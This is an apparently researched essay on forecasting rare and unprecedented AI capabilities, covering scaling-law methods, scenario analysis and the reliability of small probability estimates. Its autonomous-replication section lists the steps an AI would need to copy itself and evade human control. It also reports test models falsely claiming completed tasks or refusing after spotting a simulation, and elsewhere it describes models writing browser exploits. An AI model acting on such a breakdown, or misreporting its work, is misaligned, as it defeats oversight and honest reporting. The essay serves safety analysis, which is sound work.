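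The main comparison leaves out families in which every model scored zero without help. This makes sense for comparing forecasts of a rise, but a developer also needs to know how often the method predicts a rise that never happens.

Another of their experiments suggests that it may be unclear which of several weak models is closest to having an ability. They ranked seven models that each scored between 1.7% and 3% on Humanity's Last Exam, both by average success rate and by the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts. The two rankings had almost nothing in common. With more attempts, a model that occasionally solves many different problems can overtake one that often solves a few, so which model is closest depends on how many attempts a user will make.

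### Forecasting from scores on other tests

Most developers test their models on the same well-known benchmarks, and the results can help predict performance on other tasks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and one of them, which resembles general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, this general factor rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power.

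To forecast success on a new task, they fit

$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A} \approx \beta_1 S_1+\beta_2 S_2+\beta_3 S_3+\alpha$$

where $A$ is a model's success rate on the task and $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are its three factors. Different companies get different amounts of ability from the same computing power, but the method can combine their models because it compares them by ability. It therefore has many more points to work with than a single family provides. With only a few models at widely spaced sizes, a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump.

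Ruan and colleagues tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including subtracting three-digit numbers and unscrambling words. They fitted the formula to weaker models and used it to forecast the results of stronger ones, with much smaller errors than forecasts based on computing power alone. They published their formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts remained accurate when they checked them by September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The method also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks from the results of weaker models.

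Such a forecast predicts what a model with certain test scores will be able to do. To say when the ability will arrive, a forecaster must also predict when a model will reach those scores. The method works best on abilities that depend on the same skills as ordinary tests. If an ability depends on unusual training data, a model could have it without doing especially well on anything else.

Researchers disagree about how reliable forecasts of test results are in general. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on predicting test results from a model's error on text and found that a straight line fit closely in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*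 (2025) reports that scores on several popular tests follow the training budget directly.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the past progress of other models instead of choosing a formula. Its forecasts on 66 tasks had an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. But when a model's success rate is below 1%, a forecast with an error of this size could miss the ability entirely.

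### From two working exploits to 181

In March 2026 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Anthropic ran the test several hundred times, which cost about $4,000, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in two cases. The exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's protections (InfoQ, 2026).

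Anthropic then repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. In another 29 cases it gained control of the processor's registers, a partial success. These figures are counts, not success rates, but the difference is far too large to be luck. At Opus 4.6's rate, 181 successes would have taken tens of thousands of attempts.

Anthropic had warned in March that the gap between models' ability to find flaws and their ability to exploit them was unlikely to "last very long", according to InfoQ. The warning was correct about the direction but included no date or success rate. It also may not have been purely a forecast, because Anthropic may already have had early results when it issued the warning. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS and browser* dates the assessment of Mythos Preview to 7 April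 and says that it followed roughly a month of internal testing.

Opus 4.6's two successes showed that a model of its kind could do the task, but they alone could not have supported a numerical forecast. Suppose its success rate $p$ was 0.5%. If $-\ln p$ had halved in the next model, the success rate would have risen to 7%. If $-\ln p$ had fallen to a fifth of its value, the rate would have risen to 35%. Choosing between these forecasts would have required success rates from even weaker models and some idea of how much stronger the next model would be.

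### When the forecasts fail

All of these methods need a task that people can describe and score. PassUntil also needs a task where guessing almost never works, because lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test would hide the tiny improvements it is meant to measure. Attempts must be cheap too. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at AISI's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000. If a model succeeded once in 100,000 attempts, one success would cost $300 million to $500 million on average.

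Fine-tuning and hints need fewer attempts, but they require solved examples. Nobody has these for an open mathematical problem. Experts may be able to write them for a dangerous task, but the examples would be hazardous, and fine-tuning on them could create the model the developer wants to avoid.

The weaker models must also show some sign of improvement, such as rare successes, a response to help or better related scores. Researchers may be able to find an earlier sign inside the model. Howe (2026) reports in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that in small models a known internal precursor forms early enough to predict when the ability will appear in individual training runs. The paper has a single author and covers only abilities whose internal mechanism researchers already understand.

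Finally, the larger model has to be trained in a similar way to the smaller ones. Snell and colleagues warn that their forecasts may not hold for a model with a different design, or for one that learns from another model's outputs. Reinforcement learning is a particular difficulty because it can make a rare success common without changing the model's size. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with an invented programming language, a forecast based on parameter count would have missed the entire rise in success, because the model had four billion parameters throughout.

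## Anticipating capabilities of which there is no example

Sometimes weaker models show no sign of an ability, and perhaps no test could reveal one. A forecaster can then work back from a harm to the abilities it would require, ask whether anything known rules out the ability, consider what abilities that already exist separately could do in combination, or run an open-ended search for surprising behaviour. Each of these four methods has a typical way of going wrong.

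### Working back from a harm

The forecaster describes a harm precisely, lists everything that would have to happen first, and keeps splitting the items until each is a task someone could test. Engineers call the formal version fault tree analysis. At each branch, an event needs either all of its causes or only one.

To cut off a town's water, for example, an agent has to get into the pumps' control network and keep the pumps off long enough to matter. It could get in by finding a flaw in the software, obtaining a password or deceiving an employee. If each route has an independent 10% chance of success, the agent's chance of getting in is 27%. A tester who thought only of software flaws would estimate it at 10%.

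The most common failure is an incomplete tree. The harm looks easier to cause than it is if the forecaster leaves out something the agent needs, and harder if she leaves out an alternative route, as happened when the agents that Højmark and colleagues tested skipped the expected milestones.

People also can't draw a fault tree for a harm that nobody has thought of. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that AI systems may have very different abilities from people because they learn from different material. For instance, a language model that also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that experts miss.

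### Asking whether anything known forbids it

The forecaster first states the ability exactly, including the time and resources allowed, and checks whether mathematical proofs or physical laws rule it out. She then looks for a person, animal or machine that already has the ability. If there is one, the ability is clearly possible, and she can estimate what it would take to build a system that has it.

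Some abilities are impossible at any level of intelligence. For example, no system can reliably guess a long random password on the first try. But most of the abilities that worry people are clearly possible, because humans have them.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI, uses the human brain in this way. He argues that a neural network could learn any mental task that a brain can perform if it had:

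- about $10^{15}$ calculations per second to run on;
- about $10^{24}$ calculations for training;
- as much training data as a person takes in while learning;
- a good enough training algorithm.

Erdil thinks that developers already have the first three for most tasks and lack only the algorithm. Evolution found one, and he estimates from physical limits that it used far less than $10^{45}$ calculations. AI developers had used between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ in total. He assumes that the number of calculations needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what developers have used and $10^{45}$, and that their total will grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. Starting from $10^{30}$, that growth covers three of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this in case his model is wrong,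 which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He argues that the real chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

Forecasters who use this method often conclude that something will probably happen because nothing forbids it. Erdil avoids this mistake by calculating a probability, but his result depends heavily on the upper limit for the number of calculations needed. If human researchers search much more efficiently than evolution and need at most $10^{36}$ calculations, the same thousandfold growth covers three of six orders of magnitude, and the chance before any discount is 50%.

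The opposite mistake is to assume that a limit of current methods is permanent. Erdil quotes an influential 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, which estimated how many jobs computers could take over. They reasoned that what a computer can do ultimately depends on whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency. That described most software at the time reasonably well, but language models now do many tasks for which nobody has written the rules.

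### Combining abilities that exist separately

A new ability may only require combining existing ones. The forecaster lists what models, tools and people can already do, looks for combinations that would matter, works out what it would take to join the parts, and tests the result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) suggests, for example, that a system that writes better code might also write code to replicate itself.

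People may supply some of the parts of a new capability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) discusses an example from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. The people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one are almost entirely different groups. A model that taught those who want to use one how to make it could create a danger even if it provided nothing that experts don't already know.

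Combining the parts of a task can be a separate ability from doing each part, which is easy to overlook. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that lacked this ability. They could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that genetic engineers use, but struggled to design a whole plasmid, for example because they put the sequences in the wrong order.

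A forecaster can also dismiss a combination too quickly because a part is missing. Barnett and Thiergart point out that models can learn from material they encounter during a task. A system that narrowly fails a test of every component might therefore reach the necessary level while doing the task.

A more practical problem is that abilities combine in far more ways than anyone could test properly. A list of 100 abilities contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. One way to choose which combinations to test is to start with a harm and ask which abilities would be needed to cause it.

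### Searching openly

The other three methods need a person to name the ability first. In an open search, people or models try many different tasks and record whatever surprises them. Users do this informally with every new model. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, automated the process by having one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". Both roles can go to the same model. The search repeats four steps:

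1. The scientist sees a random selection of earlier tasks and proposes a new type of task, with instructions and a scoring method.
2. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it isn't new and interesting.
3. The subject attempts the task several times.
4. The software scores the attempts and records an ability if the subject succeeds consistently, or a weakness if it fails consistently.

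In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o played both roles for 5,000 rounds and produced 1,330 new tasks at a cost of about 10 cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups and included puzzles, programming, creative writing and the interpretation of legal texts. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online. But when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it didn't replace "dog".

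Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers mostly agreed with the automatic scores, with an F1 score of 0.86 (where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was lower on tasks people found very difficult, and the automatic scoring was slightly too generous overall.

The search was far from complete when it stopped. About 27% of all proposals passed the novelty test, and around 20% were still passing at the end. At that rate, another 1,000 rounds would have added close to 200 tasks. Repeated runs produced similar collections. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives a stable picture of a model, but it could also mean that every run missed the same kinds of task.

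An open search may keep producing variations of familiar tasks without reaching the ability that matters. The scientist has to think of the task and write a way to score it, and the scores are least reliable on the hardest tasks. The method also requires consistent success, so if the subject could solve a task only once in a thousand attempts, the search would almost certainly record a weakness. The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models may invent better tasks, but requiring consistent success would still hide rare abilities.

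### Autonomous replication

An AI system replicates autonomously if it copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* is a set of tests for the abilities this would take. AISI used a form of fault tree analysis to work back from replication to four requirements. The system has to:

- get hold of its own weights;
- obtain money or computing power;
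- install itself on new computers;
- stay in operation there and avoid coming back under human control.

AISI divided these into 20 evaluations, such as opening an account with a cloud provider or setting up copies across a network of simulated machines.

Nothing we know of makes it impossible for an AI model to replicate itself. Its weights are data that a computer can copy, and computer worms have spread from machine to machine for decades. A large model needs much more expensive hardware than a worm, which is why money and computing power are on the list. People and ordinary software already rent servers, make payments and install programs, so most of the steps have been done separately.

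People described this ability well before any model was known to have it. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini models on related tasks, and the models failed every unguided run at every milestone in the test described earlier. In AISI's first RepliBench results, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest form. Every model failed a simulated identity check like those that banks use, although AISI expected newer image generators to help models pass it.

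The testers also noticed behaviour they hadn't set out to find. Some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, and others recognised that the test environment was simulated and refused to continue. Some of the recorded failures are therefore weak evidence of what the models can or can't do.

According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still considered models unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions. The tests are simplified, and a real system would have to complete several of these steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

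As in AISI's simulated network attack, an average score can hide the steps that stop most runs. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep their access.

In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try. Consistent failure is more informative, because a model that can't do one of the listed tasks probably can't replicate by the routes AISI considered. But a model would need fewer of those abilities if a person willingly rented servers for it. The 60% figure is also more than a year old and predates much stronger models such as Claude Mythos Preview, so the best current models may well score higher.

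### Precursors and their timing

A *precursor* is a weaker or partial ability, such as one of the parts of replication, that people expect to appear before a dangerous one. If testers find no precursor in the current model, the developer may assume that it can safely continue until the next test. Barnett and Thiergart note that this assumption underlies several companies' safety policies, some of which call the expected gap a "safety buffer". The assumption holds only if a precursor exists, testers can measure it, and they find it before the dangerous ability arrives.

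Barnett and Thiergart describe three possible outcomes:

- **Early warning.** Testers find the precursor in time for the developer to prepare.
- **A gap that is too short.** The precursor comes first, but the dangerous ability appears before the next scheduled test.
- **No warning.** The dangerous ability appears without an earlier precursor, perhaps because one change produces both at once.

A natural reply to the second problem is to test more often. Suppose the dangerous ability appears when training computation is $g$ times the level at which the precursor appears, and the developer tests each time computation grows by a factor of $r$. A test is certain to fall inside the gap if $r$ is no larger than $g$. Otherwise, if the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the chance is

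$$\frac{\ln g}{\ln r}$$

| Growth in computation from precursor to danger | Test after every fourfold increase | Test after every doubling | Test after every 25% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 29% | 58% | 100% |
| 1.1 times | 7% | 14% | 43% |
| No gap | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Safety margins help in a similar way. A developer that acts when a model passes a precursor test 10% of the time, instead of 60%, effectively chooses an earlier precursor and widens the gap.

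Neither measure gives advance warning if there is no gap, as the last row shows. More frequent tests only shorten the time before someone discovers the danger. A margin doesn't help because the precursor score stays at zero until the dangerous ability has also arrived.

Choosing a component of the dangerous ability as the precursor gives some protection. If a model can't replicate without obtaining computing power, it can't learn to replicate before it learns to obtain computing power. But it might gain both abilities in the same training run. The protection also disappears if the model can replicate by another route that doesn't need the component.

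The gap may not depend on training. In one test of common software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. Barnett and Thiergart report that after Google's Project Naptime gave the same model new scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A developer who tested only after each increase in training computation would not have scheduled a test between those two results, because the model hadn't changed.

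Without early warning, testers may still find a dangerous ability in the finished model before the public can use it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could prevent misuse if the tests are thorough and nobody steals the weights. Testing the finished model helps less if the system itself might cause harm during training or while the company uses it internally.

Real cases may not fit neatly into one category. Claude Opus 4.6's two working Firefox exploits gave a warning, but Anthropic published them only about a month before the results for Mythos Preview, which may have left too little time to act on the warning.

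### Separating scenarios from probabilities

Insurers can't use past claims to price insurance against a disaster that has never happened, so the US government's terrorism insurance programme asks them to estimate their losses from an invented one. In an exercise that Carpenter and colleagues describe, the invented disaster was a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The programme gave insurers the date, the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind.

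*Dark Speculation* proposes a similar process for AI, with an estimate of probability as well as losses. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. One group writes detailed scenarios, which moves events from the third category to the second. A separate group of underwriters, people experienced in pricing risks, estimates how likely each event is and how large the losses would be. An agency combines the results with data on real events, publishes them and starts another round.

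For one type of event, the expected loss per year is $\lambda\xi$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of events per year and $\xi$ is the average loss from each. Suppose recorded AI accidents cost $10 million a year, and the underwriters give an imagined disaster a 1-in-500 chance per year and a loss of $50 billion. The disaster adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, for a total of $110 million. An analyst who relied only on past accidents would estimate the loss at only $10 million.

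The separation matters because someone who has spent weeks on a frightening story may come to find it likely. In the same example, a sceptical underwriter might put the chance at 1 in 50,000, so the disaster would add only $1 million. But if the underwriters share the writers' fears, the process can produce a false alarm backed by an official estimate. Carpenter and colleagues consider this possibility and warn that a horrifying scenario should not automatically lead to the strictest regulation.

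It is also hard to assign a probability to a detailed scenario. The insurers needed to know where the bomb went off to estimate the damage, but the chance of a bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero, and much lower than the chance of a similar attack in some city. Underwriters therefore have to estimate the probability of the whole class of events a scenario represents, and they may disagree about what belongs to it.

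Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model rather than a trial. In the basic model, analysts who ignore imagined events underestimate the risk, but this result assumes that the underwriters are right on average, which nobody can check for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The process also misses whatever nobody imagines, and a group that has studied a hundred scenarios may become too confident that it has covered everything. Publishing scenarios could give attackers ideas, and a hostile AI system might deliberately choose an action that wasn't on the list.

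### Trends and imagination

A forecaster could extrapolate measured trends instead of inventing scenarios. Erdil argues that this works well for tasks that AI systems can already partly do, but badly for tasks on which they score close to zero. If every past score is zero, a linear extrapolation will predict zero for every future date.

Erdil gives examples of forecasts that missed new abilities. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, all of which were prominent by 2025. Economists later described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, just before systems that generate text and images became dominant. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years, based on the tasks that existing systems could help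 with. Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for a better version of those systems, but expects future systems to do many tasks that the 2024 systems couldn't do at all.

The argument is strongest when progress depends on a new method. When progress depends on larger models, there may be a trend that small samples miss, as Hu and colleagues found by counting successes as rare as one in 100,000. A measured success rate near zero can therefore mean either that there is no trend to extrapolate or that nobody has taken enough samples to detect it.

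Erdil's examples also show only one kind of error, in which an ability arrived although the trends gave no sign of it. To judge whether imagining abilities works better than extrapolating trends, one would also have to count the imagined abilities that never arrived, and there is no limit to how many of those someone can invent.

Suppose a team writes 1,000 scenarios, and five of them describe abilities that will appear within ten years. If reviewers accept 80% of those five and 10% of the rest, they will pass four correct scenarios and about 100 false ones, so each accepted scenario has only about a 4% chance of coming true. If the team writes 10,000 more scenarios and none of them are correct, reviewers will pass about 1,000 more false ones, and the chance will fall below 0.4%. Writing more scenarios helps only if some of the new ones are correct or the review gets stricter.

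Measured trends are the better starting point for predicting abilities that systems already show. Where there is no trend, forecasters have to imagine possible abilities, but they need a way to discard most of them.

### Which scenarios are useful

A scenario is useful if someone could investigate it or act on it. The table compares two scenarios on five questions. In one, a model replicates autonomously. In the other, a model discovers unknown laws of physics and uses them to escape from its computer.

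| Question | Autonomous replication | Escape through unknown physics |
|---|---|---|
| What would count as success? | Copies running on outside computers without human help | Nobody can say what to look for |
| What steps lead to it? | Four stages, each with known methods | One step that nobody can describe |
| What resources would it need? | Money, hardware and access, all of which people can estimate | Unknown |
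| What could someone do to prevent it? | Protect the weights, check customers' identities, monitor rented servers | Nothing specific |
| What evidence would make it less likely? | Strong models failing well-designed tests of a necessary stage | None that anyone can currently collect |

The question about prevention comes from *Dark Speculation*, according to which the most useful scenarios contain a pivotal step that somebody could change. A scenario whose outcome nobody can change doesn't help anyone decide what to do. But if the attacker in a scenario depends on a model's answer to a particular request, for example, the developer can monitor for that request.

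A scenario that passes all five may still be too unlikely to matter, so a reviewer other than its author should estimate its probability. Vivid details can make a scenario more convincing without making it more likely. If it depends on ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are true is only 11%. The reviewer should identify which details the harm depends on and ignore the rest.

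A scenario that fails the test may still come true. In 1900 nobody could have described the steps to a nuclear weapon, because physicists hadn't yet discovered the atomic nucleus. A forecaster who had imagined such a weapon would have been right, but would have had nothing to measure until physicists discovered fission in 1938. Forecasters can therefore benefit from keeping a record of rejected scenarios and asking the same questions about them again after a major discovery.

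## How far a very small probability estimate can be trusted

A reviewer who dismisses a scenario as too unlikely is relying on a small probability estimate, so it matters where the estimate came from. Lottery operators can confidently state a chance of one in many millions because they know exactly how the draw works, but nobody understands an AI system that well. A small probability for one of its abilities comes either from a calculation, which may contain a mistake, or from people's judgement, which may be unreliable for probabilities that small.

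### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If $c$ is the calculated probability, $f$ is the chance that the argument is flawed and $d$ is the chance of the event if it is flawed, a reader's credence in the event should be

$$(1-f)\,c + f\,d$$

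Suppose a safety report calculates the risk of a disaster as 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw contributes $10^{-3}\times10^{-2}$, or $10^{-5}$, and the calculated risk adds only $10^{-9}$. She should put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, the report would almost certainly have been flawed.

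A reader would reach the same estimate of the risk whether a report gave the probability of a disaster as one in a trillion or said the disaster was impossible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster at a particle collider. A mistake somewhere in the argument is so much more likely than this that a reader's credence should depend almost entirely on the chance of such a mistake.

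A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report says. But when the calculated risk is almost zero, nearly any error will make that figure too low. Correcting for flaws hardly changes larger risks, so a calculated 10% would stay at practically 10%.

Serious flaws in scientific papers are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. The mistake may be in the calculation, the model of the situation or the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was far too low because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

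For AI capabilities, the forecasting model is often the weakest part of the estimate. The chance that Claude Opus 4.5 would complete a 200-hour task was 1 in 3 trillion with one fitted curve and 10% with another. Even a forecaster who was 99% sure of the first curve, and gave the second the remaining 1%, should therefore estimate about 1 in 1,000.

### Bombs and colliders

In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, physicists at Los Alamos, calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was unlikely because the heated air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could release it. But they wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

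Eight years later, designers at the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo test to release 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers made this mistake even though they were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high.

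The safety reviews of particle colliders show that a flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. One analysis used the rate of natural collisions between cosmic rays to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

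The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety review. The review used the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but observers will always find that their planet has survived, however dangerous the collisions are. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the review's own limit.

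A later review of the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used several arguments in case one failed. Several physical theories imply that any black hole the collider made would evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, a black hole could be dangerous only if it could lose its electric charge, which current physics suggests it couldn't. If that is wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

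### Whether a guess can correct a calculation

One objection is that the chance of a flaw, and the chance of disaster if there is one, are guesses. In the example of the safety report, these guesses raised the reader's estimate of the risk ten thousandfold. If she had put the chance that a flaw would lead to disaster at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100, her estimate would have been only 2 in a billion. Someone who wanted to make an activity look dangerous could choose the higher number, even if the activity was as harmless as dropping a pencil.

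Ord and colleagues answer the pencil example by noting that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. More generally, if a report's argument is flawed, the reader should give disaster the same probability she would have given it had she never seen the report. That probability is tiny for an activity that people have carried out billions of times without harm, but it is much harder to estimate for a new kind of AI system.

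*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from experts. They have no alternative when they must make a choice, because doing nothing is one of the options. Even a rough guess can matter. Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, and a reader's correction would raise it to about one in 100,000. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that her correction is right, and would otherwise accept the report's figure, she should still put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk.

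The best way to reduce the effect of the guesses is to find more arguments. Suppose a safety argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it fails is also 1 in 100. The possible flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 10,000. With three independent arguments of the same quality, all three would have to fail, so the added risk falls to 1 in 100 million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three depend on the same false assumption, the added risk rises to about 1 in 100,000.

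The same is true of evidence about AI systems. A developer might argue that a model can't replicate itself because it failed both the whole task and separate tests of the steps. The two results support each other if the main worry is an error in scoring one of the tests. If the worry is that the testers didn't elicit the model's full ability, they add little to each other, because the same problem would probably make the model fail both.

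### What happened to outcomes that forecasters called unlikely

When nobody can calculate a probability, the usual alternative is to ask people with relevant knowledge or a good forecasting record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people who had made unusually accurate short-term forecasts. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known.

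In one question, forecasters predicted when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that language models reached on three standard tests.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
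|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A single surprise is weak evidence of a bad forecast, because if a well-calibrated forecaster gives 2.3% to each of 43 events, about one of them should happen on average. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress, but the same general improvement in language models probably caused all four, so they are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be.

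Forecasts also improved as the date approached. In March 2025, the Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had a median forecast of November 2025. That was much closer to the actual date than the 2022 forecasts were, although it came from only 15 people and the question covered only publicly available models.

In another FRI study, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters judged that AI could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025, summary on social media). This increase depended on AI systems reaching a certain level of ability, which the participants did not generally expect before 2030. Tests indicated that models had reached it by early 2025. The participants were therefore wrong by years about when AI would reach this level, and nobody can yet check their estimate of the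 harm.

These examples alone would be misleading, because many of the events the tournament's forecasters called unlikely did not happen. FRI reports that this is partly why individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The forecasters also expected too much progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

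Forecasters therefore seem to have underestimated AI progress specifically, rather than change in general. Raising every small probability would have made their forecasts worse on the events that never happened. Raising small probabilities for AI capabilities might be reasonable, but the evidence for doing so comes from a few questions over a few years.

In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director describes a project with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that, by 2030, an independent body such as METR would conclude that the best models could autonomously replicate, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They would raise their estimate of the risk from AI this century from 0.1% to 1% if that happened. By summer 2025, the best models had already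 scored over 60% on AISI's tests of the separate steps, but nobody has shown a model completing the whole process in the real world.

### Why forecasts of 1% are hard to check

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events to which she gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time. Checking this takes many events. If she correctly gave 1% to each of 38 independent events, there would be a 68% chance that none of them happened. If the true chance of each was 3%, there would still be a 31% chance that none happened, in which case her record would look the same. Distinguishing a true rate of 1% from 2% fairly reliably would take about 800 events. By the rule of three, checking forecasts of one in a million would take about three million events, even if none of them happened.

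The best evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from much more likely events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the US intelligence tournaments that established superforecasters' reputation deliberately used questions about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. They report critics' objection that it may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated on such rare events. They reply that anyone who decides which long-term risks to take seriously is already judging their probabilities, so those judgements are worth trying to improve.

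Long-range forecasts also take a long time to check. *Long range subjective probability* examines predictions from 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and about which countries would have nuclear weapons. Researchers had to wait until 2022 to score them all. An AI developer deciding on a training run this year can't wait that long for evidence of how accurate its advisers' forecasts are.

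Success with short-term questions also does not show whose small probabilities to trust. In FRI's tournament, participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks.

The *Brier score*, the usual way of scoring forecasts, makes matters worse because it barely penalizes errors in very small probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 0.01% is wrong by a factor of 100 but scores only about 0.0001 worse per question, on average, than one who says 1%. A logarithmic score, $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability given to whatever happened, penalizes the error more heavily. If the event happens, the forecaster who said 1% scores 4.6 and the one who said 0.01% scores 9.2 (lower is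 better). But this larger penalty appears only when one of the rare events occurs.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. These scores are available within weeks, and they reward people for understanding views they don't share. But they can't reveal an error that everyone makes. Someone who correctly predicted in 2022 that superforecasters would give an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance would have scored well without learning anything about how likely the medal was.

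### Asking people for small probabilities

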